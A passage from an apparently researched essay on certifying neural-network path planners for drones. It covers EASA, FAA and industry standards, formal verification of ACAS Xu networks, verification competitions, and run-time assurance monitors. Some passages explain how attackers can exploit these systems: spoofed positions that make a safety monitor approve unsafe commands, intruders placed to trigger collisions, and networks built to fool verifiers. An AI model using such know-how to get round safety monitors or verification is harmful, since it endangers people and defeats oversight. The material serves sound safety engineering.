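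Checking a system across its input domain works best if the domain is small enough to cover almost completely. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) applies this approach to VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises an aircraft to climb or descend. The main inputs are four numbers: the height difference between two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, and the time until they come close horizontally. Dividing each input into 100 steps gives 100 million combinations, which a computer could check in minutes. By comparison, the number of possible depth images with 163,840 pixels and 256 values per pixel is almost 400,000 digits long.

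Checking 100 million points in a planner's input domain still leaves gaps between them, which formal verification can sometimes close. Even so, the evidence within that domain could be better than what most conventional software has. A tester would know the planner's command in practically every situation it may face and could compare each command with a written safety rule. These checks would also expose most of the odd reactions that adversarial perturbations exploit, because a perturbed input is another point in the domain.

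A learned planner might be certifiable if it does one simple job, such as adjusting a drone's speed on a fixed route when one other aircraft approaches. Zongo and colleagues' policy does something close to this, but it takes up to 36 numbers as input, and even ten possible values for each would give 10³⁶ combinations. A planner that steers through unfamiliar streets using depth images would be much harder to certify.

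A developer also has to combine the tests, the training record and the limits of the domain into one argument. *AMLAS* is a method for building such an argument for machine learning, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning. The paper's example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision. The method organises the evidence and can reveal gaps, but it can't compensate for weak evidence.

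Aviation's most advanced effort to certify a neural network is for a perception system. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company, jointly studied design assurance for neural networks in 2020 and 2021. Daedalean then sought approval for PilotEye, which detects other aircraft with a camera. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, gives its target as level C, and AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes it as adding redundancy to existing traffic-avoidance systems. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* quotes an EASA manager as saying that an AI traffic detector might gain approval early in 2026, but a search found no announcement of such an approval.

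PilotEye is a detector, so it is only a partial precedent for certifying a learned planner. A detector's mistake doesn't change what the camera records next unless somebody acts on it, so engineers can test the detector on images collected in advance. A policy's commands determine where the drone goes and therefore what it observes. A small error can take the drone to places that aren't in the test data, and every retraining changes which places it visits.

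Even testing a planner on every input in its domain wouldn't protect it from false information. If an attacker spoofed a position inside the domain, the planner would respond as it did in testing, but the drone would be somewhere else. A learned planner with a narrow domain could therefore be nearly as predictable as A*, but like A*, its responses would only be as good as the data it receives.

### Current rules and reinforcement learning

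In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people: Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. A learned planner on a drone without a remote pilot belongs at Level 3.

The 2024 edition of EASA's concept paper covered systems only up to Level 2. The next edition, Proposed Issue 03, added reinforcement learning and Level 3 (EASA, 2026). It was published on 3 June 2026 and was open for comments until 12 August. Concept papers are non-binding guidance about future rules. According to the essay by mefby, Proposed Issue 03 also proposes allowing an assurance level one step lower for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, unless its failure would be catastrophic.

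EASA's formal rule proposal of November 2025, NPA 2025-07, is narrower. As Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2 and leaves reinforcement learning for later. A drone's learned planner therefore falls outside the proposal because of both its training method and its degree of autonomy. The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to the comments and that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual parts of aviation.

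The industry standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, has a similar gap. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but its first issue is limited to supervised learning, to models that no longer change in service, and to level C or below. A planner whose failure could kill people on the ground might need a higher level. The standard also excludes information security, so meeting it would not show that a system withstands an attack.

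The committee had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE now gives a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE also lists a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, due in June 2027. Reinforcement learning is planned for the second issue. Until then, a drone with A* and a learned depth estimator could fit the standard's scope better than one with a learned planner, because engineers can train a depth estimator on measured distances.

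The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. A policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen would count as learned AI. But the roadmap sets out principles for developing future guidance and doesn't give manufacturers a method for showing that such a policy is safe.

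### Which drones need certification

Most small drones never go through certification. The EU puts drone flights into three categories. The open category, which needs no authorisation, covers low-risk flights with drones under 25 kilograms, normally within the pilot's sight and below 120 metres. It excludes autonomous flights, so a drone that chooses its own route with no pilot able to intervene falls into one of the other two.

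In the specific category, the operator assesses the risk of the planned flights and applies to a national authority for permission. Riskier flights bring closer scrutiny of the drone's design, and for the riskiest flights in this category the drone needs a type certificate, the design approval that airliners also need. The certified category covers flights that carry people or certain dangerous cargo, and flights of large drones over crowds. A drone that uses a learned planner to inspect an isolated pipeline might therefore need only an operating permission, while one that uses the same planner to carry passengers would need full certification.

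In the United States, drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) flown under the ordinary small-drone rules need no airworthiness certificate. Those rules normally require a remote pilot to keep the drone in sight. For flights beyond sight, the FAA proposed in August 2025 to replace the usual certification with a manufacturer's declaration that the design meets accepted standards.

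## What has been proved about neural networks that steer aircraft

Formal verification can prove that a statement about a learned planner holds for every input in some range, including untested inputs. This gives the developer part of what the proofs about A* give. Much of the early work used one set of networks, a prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system that Bertoin and colleagues' attacker exploited.

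### Why a table became 45 networks

ACAS Xu consults a table that its designers computed by solving a Markov decision process. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 45 networks that replaced the table need less than 3 megabytes.

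The system takes seven inputs: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It uses a separate network for each combination of nine time values and five kinds of previous advice. Each network takes the other five inputs, has six layers of 50 neurons, and outputs five scores, one for each option. The system chooses the option with the lowest score, which is either to advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to one side, or to report that the drone is clear of conflict.

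An engineer can check a table entry by entry, but a network also gives advice for the values between entries, where the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier testing can't rule out bad advice. Still, these networks are easier to check than a learned planner, because the table supplies a reference answer.

### Two neurons and four cases

The neurons in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A tiny network with one input x and two ReLUs might compute the size of a turn as

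h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each neuron separately. Both h₁ and h₂ can range from 0 to 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. The requirement is true, but this bound is too loose to prove it because it ignores that both neurons depend on the same x and can't both output 1 at once.

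Splitting into cases solves this. Each neuron is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, outputting zero. Within each case the network is a plain linear formula:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible x | Formula | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | y = x | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | y = −x | 1 |
| Active | Active | Only 0 | y = 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | Only 0 | y = 0 | 0 |

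The largest value in any case is 1, which proves the requirement. But each added neuron doubles the number of cases, so the 300 neurons of one ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

In practice, a program can skip most of the cases. If the first neuron in the example is active, x is at least 0, so the second neuron outputs zero and the program doesn't need to split that case further.

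### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the allowed range that breaks the requirement. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. At first it lets neurons violate the ReLU rule, so a neuron might have an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. If every case ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample and the requirement holds. Reluplex often had to split only about 10% of the neurons.

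Katz and colleagues tested ten requirements. The table shows six of them.

| Situation | Requirement | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead (two requirements) | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks each | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
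| Intruder near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | Time ran out |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample in 1 network | 11 hours |

The runs that produced an answer for the ten requirements took about ten days of computing in total. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a difference, also seen in simulations, between the network and the original table. The developers planned to retrain the network.

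Another requirement was that a network should never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the intruder is distant and slow, but 35 of 36 networks did. The developers later judged this acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice.

Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to test whether small perturbations could change one network's advice. They chose five inputs and allowed each input's five numbers to change by up to δ. For three of the inputs, Reluplex proved that no perturbation up to δ = 0.1 could change the advice. For the other two, it found adversarial perturbations at δ = 0.05 but proved that none existed at δ = 0.025. Unlike a failed attack with FGSM or PGD, these proofs cover every perturbation within the limit.

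However, such a proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input, and larger neighbourhoods take much longer to check. At one of the five inputs, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for δ = 0.1. A proof for all inputs at once requires two copies of the network side by side, and Katz and colleagues managed that only for small networks.

### From one decision to a whole flight

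Each of these proofs covers only a single decision. A network can meet the requirement to turn when an intruder is directly ahead, and the drone can still hit the intruder. If the network advised a strong left turn in one second and a strong right turn in the next, every decision would satisfy the requirement, but the drone would continue almost straight ahead. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) similarly points out that a policy may be robust to perturbations at every time step, yet small errors can add up to an accident over a long flight, because each command changes what the policy observes next.

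Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the prototype prevents collisions over a whole encounter. They assumed easy conditions, with perfect sensors, a drone that followed the advice at once, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 152 metres of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

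Their method works backwards from the collisions. It divides all possible collisions into about 1.3 million groups by position, speed and heading. For each group, it computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and runs the networks to check whether they would have given the advice that leads to the collision. It then repeats this for each earlier second. An ordinary encounter can end in a collision from that group if, and only if, a chain of these steps reaches back to a point outside the system's range of 18.5 kilometres.

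Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which kept the number of checks finite. Each check then only required running a network, without splitting into cases. A collision in the rounded system may not occur in the original one, so they replayed each collision they found without rounding.

The search usually found real collisions in less than a minute. In one, the drone had already moved out of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Those angles are the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

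Bak and Tran then restricted the drone's speed to between 305 and 366 metres per second, around the speed of sound. They proved in about 32 minutes that the rounded system is safe at those speeds. The proof applies to a real aircraft only if its software rounds the inputs the same way. They found a collision in the original system at 294 metres per second.

Random testing is much worse at finding these failures. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal heights, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions. When the aircraft started at different heights and converged, they found an average of only 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million encounters. An attacker who controlled the intruder wouldn't have to wait for such an encounter. The intruder flies straight in these examples, so the attacker would need only the right starting position and speed. Both studies examined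 an early prototype, so they don't show that later versions of ACAS Xu have the same faults.

### Proofs about real numbers

A proof may also fail because a computer rounds its calculations. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, and subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. Two programs that add up a neuron's inputs in a different order can therefore get slightly different results from the same network.

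Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but conceded that their safeguards didn't guarantee correct proofs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that broke robustness properties certified by a complete verifier, a type that should always reach the right answer given enough time. They also built networks that caused another verifier to give wrong results, which suggests that a dishonest supplier could design a network to pass verification when it should fail.

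A verifier can allow for rounding by requiring a margin. If rounding can change each score by at most 0.0001, and the verifier proves that the right advice has the best score by at least 0.001, that advice will still have the best score after rounding. But the verifier then can't prove requirements that hold by less than the required margin.

### The networks that tools can handle now

Newer verifiers use tighter bounds, so they need fewer splits. In the two-neuron example, a straight line from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1 lies on or above the first neuron's output everywhere, and a mirrored line does the same for the second:

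h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2

h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding them gives y ≤ 1, because the two x terms cancel. This proves the requirement without splitting. The program α,β-CROWN combines bounds of this kind with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It won the international competition for neural network verifiers in 2025 and 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the 2025 competition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

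In the 2026 competition, the time limits for 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks averaged just under two minutes. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The classifier has 150,528 inputs, close to the 163,840 pixels in Hickling and colleagues' depth image.

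These numbers are the sizes of the problems the tools were given, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. Size is also a poor measure of difficulty. The questions about the largest network range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. Changing one pixel probably leaves most neurons firmly active or inactive, so there are few cases to split. Letting every pixel vary makes the problem far harder, and even a complete answer would only cover small changes to one picture.

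Ladner and colleagues also tightened the rules on rounding. A counterexample must now meet the conditions on the input exactly. If its output falls short of breaking the requirement by an amount small enough that rounding could explain it, the tool that found it still earns its points, and the result doesn't count against another tool's proof.

The competition includes one problem about a drone controller. The verifier has to prove that the controller returns a simplified quadcopter, which moves only in a vertical plane, to a stable state. The problem's network has only 275 parameters, and another small network models the physics of flight.

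A separate competition tests whole sequences of decisions. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that start with a set of possible states and calculate a set that is certain to contain every state one step later. They repeat this until the end of the flight. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the controller is safe from every starting point in the first set.

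One of the tools, CORA, verified a quadcopter controller in 33 seconds. The network has three layers of 64 neurons and doesn't choose a route. The proof covers five seconds of flight, in which the network makes 50 decisions. It shows that the drone reaches a chosen height and stays near it, for many slightly different starting positions and speeds.

VerticalCAS, the climb-and-descend system, has few enough inputs to check almost completely. CORA tested it at four starting speeds, each under two assumptions about the pilot's reaction. CORA proved three of the eight combinations safe for ten seconds and found violations in the other five.

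The closest proof found for a path planner trained by reinforcement learning concerns a simplified robot on a flat map. Its network has two layers of 64 neurons and makes 30 decisions in six seconds to steer the robot past one obstacle to a goal. CORA verified this network in 412 seconds. It verified a second network, trained on whole sets of states instead of single ones, in 2.3 seconds. Robust training can therefore make a policy easier to verify as well as harder to attack. But both proofs cover only one obstacle in a fixed place and starting positions within a square 0.2 units wide. A drone in an unfamiliar street would need a new proof for every arrangement of obstacles.

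Longer flights are harder to verify because the calculated sets tend to grow. If each step overestimated the set's width by 10%, the set would be about 45 times too wide after 40 steps. A spacecraft docking policy trained by reinforcement learning, with two layers of 256 neurons, had a similar problem. Simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated sets grew so large that CORA could neither prove the policy safe over 40 seconds nor show that it was unsafe.

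### A simple monitor for an unproved planner

Run-time assurance avoids the need to prove anything about the network. The most common form is the Simplex design, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) divides into an unverified main controller, a verified backup controller, and a verified monitor that switches between them. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. A quadcopter's backup could be to brake and hover.

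A monitor for that backup needs only the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead and the drone's speed v. It overrides the planner when

distance ≤ v·t + v²/(2a) + m

where t is the longest delay before the brakes take effect, including the time between checks, a is the braking deceleration, and m is a safety margin. With t = 0.3 seconds, a = 4 metres per second squared and m = 1 metre:

| Speed | Distance flown during the delay | Braking distance | Override at |
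|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.5 m | 3.1 m | 5.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 3.0 m | 12.5 m | 16.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 4.5 m | 28.1 m | 33.6 m |

If the drone can't speed up during the delay and the obstacle doesn't move, the drone always stops at least 1 metre short. This holds whatever the planner does, even if its policy has never been tested or an attacker is altering its depth images, provided the monitor's own inputs are right.

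A control barrier function does the same job more gently. It is a number h that is positive when the drone is safe and zero at the limit, such as the distance to an obstacle minus 2 metres. The monitor requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −k·h

so h may fall quickly when it is large but must fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero. For a drone flying straight at a wall, h falls at the drone's speed, and the rule becomes

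speed ≤ k × (distance − 2)

With k = 0.4 per second, the drone may fly at up to 10 metres per second at 27 metres from the wall, 6 at 17 metres, and 2 at 7 metres. If the policy commands 10 metres per second at 17 metres, the monitor lowers the speed to 6 and can leave the turn command unchanged. A higher k would let the drone fly faster near the wall, but at 10 metres per second it would require braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. The drone loses some time because the smooth slowdown begins at 27 metres instead of 16.5.

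The backup controller needs its own evidence of safety, which is hard to provide if it is also complex. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof of the backup's safety with checks during operation, so neither controller has to be verified. In one case study, groups of F-16s steered by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

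ASTM International has published F3269, a standard practice for run-time assurance in aircraft. It lets a developer focus the strictest evidence on the parts that keep the aircraft within its limits, rather than on the complex function. For a learned planner, the developer could then verify a few lines of braking logic with ordinary software methods, but the network would remain unproved.

But the monitor enforces only the rules somebody has written. A braking rule prevents collisions with fixed obstacles, but doesn't get the drone to its destination. Avoiding moving traffic requires a rule with a longer lookahead. When Zongo and Wei overrode their policy with a rule that had a one-second lookahead, the override made almost no difference.

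*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned flight test in which a neural network would control one aircraft following another. A run-time assurance monitor would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area, with a safety pilot ready to take over. The plan calls for simulating every scenario first and testing the monitor with a scripted controller as well as the network. No published measurements from such a flight were found.

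### When the monitor has the same false position

A monitor that calculates distance from a map and the drone's estimated position relies on the same position as the planner. Suppose a spoofer makes a drone flying at 10 metres per second appear 5 metres farther from a wall than it is. The monitor orders the drone to brake when the estimated distance is 16.5 metres, but the true distance is 11.5 metres. The drone covers 3 metres during the delay and has 8.5 metres left to brake. It hits the wall at

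√(10² − 2 × 4 × 8.5) ≈ 5.7 metres per second

The monitor and the backup have both worked exactly as designed. Until the override, the monitor approved commands that were already unsafe.

An attacker can also shift the position the other way, so that the monitor stops the drone when nothing is near. The attacker may also be able to use the safety system to steer the drone, as Bertoin and colleagues did with ACAS Xu, because an override is easier to predict than a neural network. The backup depends on sensors too, so a drone under Han and Kim's gyroscope attack might not brake as the rule assumes, even if its measured distance to the wall were correct.

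Giving the monitor its own sensor removes the simplest version of the problem. Jung and colleagues left their drone's depth images unaltered, so a monitor that measured distance directly from those images could have braked the drone before it crashed, regardless of its GPS position. An extra sensor would add weight and use power, and a short-range sensor would limit the drone's speed. With a depth camera that reaches 6 metres, like the one in Mahesh and colleagues' simulation, the rule above allows only about 5.2 metres per second. A depth camera also can't detect the edge of a no-fly zone, which exists only on a map.

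Attackers can fool depth sensors too, so a designer may combine two different sensors. If the monitor brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide a wall but only one to stop the drone. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, an attacker can hide a wall by fooling one but has to fool both to cause a false stop. The first design is usually safer for a quadcopter that can hover, though it interrupts more flights.

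A wider margin protects a drone that has no independent sensor. To tolerate a position error of up to 20 metres, the monitor in the example would have to brake the drone at 36.5 metres instead of 16.5. Like the enlarged obstacles on a classical planner's map, this margin keeps the drone out of narrow streets, and a patient spoofer may still cause a larger error than it allows for.

The margin could instead follow an upper limit on the state estimator's error, which would grow during the flight. Suppose a drone knows its position to within 1 metre at take-off and then navigates by a camera whose error grows by at most 1 metre per 100 metres flown. After a kilometre, its position estimate could be wrong by 11 metres, and the override distance at 10 metres per second would rise from 16.5 to 26.5 metres. The drone would have to fly more and more cautiously until it could confirm its position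 from a source the attacker can't reach, such as a surveyed landmark. The limit must also hold under attack, so it can't be based on ordinary GPS errors. Jung and colleagues moved PX4's estimate by tens of metres while still passing its consistency test.
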